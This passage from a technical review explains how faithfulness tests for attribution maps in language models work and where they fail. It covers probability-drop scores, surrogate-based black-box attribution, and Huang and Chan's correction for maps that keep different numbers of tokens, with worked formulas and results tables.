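where X is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the original response. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √0.36 = 0.6.

This average can hide a decisive change. If the probability of one token in a response of fifty falls to a hundredth of its former value, the score falls by only about 9%, even if that token is the word "not". The formula also conditions each token's probability on the earlier tokens of the original response, which may make that token easy to predict even after the program has removed the relevant part of the prompt.

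Many commercial models return only text, without probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for these models. A second network is trained on a model's prompts and responses to score how well a prompt and response fit together, and its scores are used to find the influential sentences in a prompt. But a change in the score is the second network's response, so it is evidence about the original model only as far as the second network imitates that model accurately.

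Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, propose measuring whether the answer is correct. Suppose a user supplies a page of software documentation whose contents the model has already learned. Removing the page hardly changes the probability of the response, so the page gets a score near zero even though it supports the answer. Trinh and colleagues therefore compare a model's accuracy with all passages, with none, with only the top-ranked ones, and with all but those.

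They also argue that a faithful method should rank passages in the same way before and after a model has learned their content. On LLaMA 3 8B, the four methods they tested fell well short of this, with overlaps of 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. This requirement suits a user who wants to check an answer against its sources, but not one who wants to know what the model relied on. A model that has learned the content may depend less on the passage, in which case a score near zero for that passage is correct.

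### Maps that remove different amounts of text

Deletion tests usually remove the same number of words for every map. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) objected that such tests treat all the removed words alike, even when their importance differs. They proposed randomly masking each word's internal representation in proportion to the word's value in the map. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (January 2026) show that this idea can make comparisons unfair.

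Huang and Chan studied a version of the test for decoder-only models, the common kind that generates text from left to right. Each token has a value sᵢ between 0 and 1 in the map. To test sufficiency, a program keeps the token with probability sᵢ and otherwise sets its representation to zero. To test comprehensiveness, it removes the token with probability sᵢ. In place of the class score, the test compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance:

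H = (1/√2) · √[ Σ (√pᵢ − √p′ᵢ)² ], summed over the whole vocabulary.

The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. For longer responses, Huang and Chan measure it at every fifth token and average the results. They divide by the distance they get when they set the whole input to zero. High values are good on both tests.

The number of tokens that the program keeps is, on average, the sum of the map's values. A map of a 100-token text with an average value of 0.1 keeps 10 tokens, and a map with an average of 0.4 keeps 40. The second map will probably get a better sufficiency score simply because the model sees more of the text. It also has an advantage on comprehensiveness, because the program removes 40 tokens instead of 10. On film reviews, with a Llama model, the uncorrected sufficiency results included:

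| Map | Tokens kept on average | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Value zeroing measures the effect of blanking a token inside the network. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Random values ranked second, ahead of every established method.

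To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise all the values in a map to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π:

(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π, summed over the m tokens.

For example, a map with the values 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 averages 0.25. With α = ½, the values become 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.45. The program can then compare the map fairly with one that already averages 0.45. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the test no longer scores the exact values the attribution method produced. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

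The correction overturned the sufficiency ranking on the film reviews. Random values dropped to last place, while attention and value zeroing rose from the bottom to the first two places. Grad-ELLM lost its lead. The same happened with a second model, Mistral.

The corrected comprehensiveness test still does poorly at separating saliency maps from random values. Averaged over five collections, random values scored better than at least two of the attribution methods on each model. Huang and Chan report that attribution methods generally overtook random values only at targets above about one half, and they don't know whether the maps or the model's need for context explains this. In a variant of the test, they fixed the attention weights at their values for the intact text, so that the model could not redirect its attention after tokens were deleted. Random values then ranked last on sufficiency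 and second to last on comprehensiveness on one of the models.

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but this is weak evidence in its favor. On one model it led by only 0.003. On the other, its lead came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions with unusually high scores, and value zeroing averaged higher on the other four datasets, 0.57 to 0.55. Huang and Chan also used the same scores to choose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset, while most of the other methods ran with their default settings.
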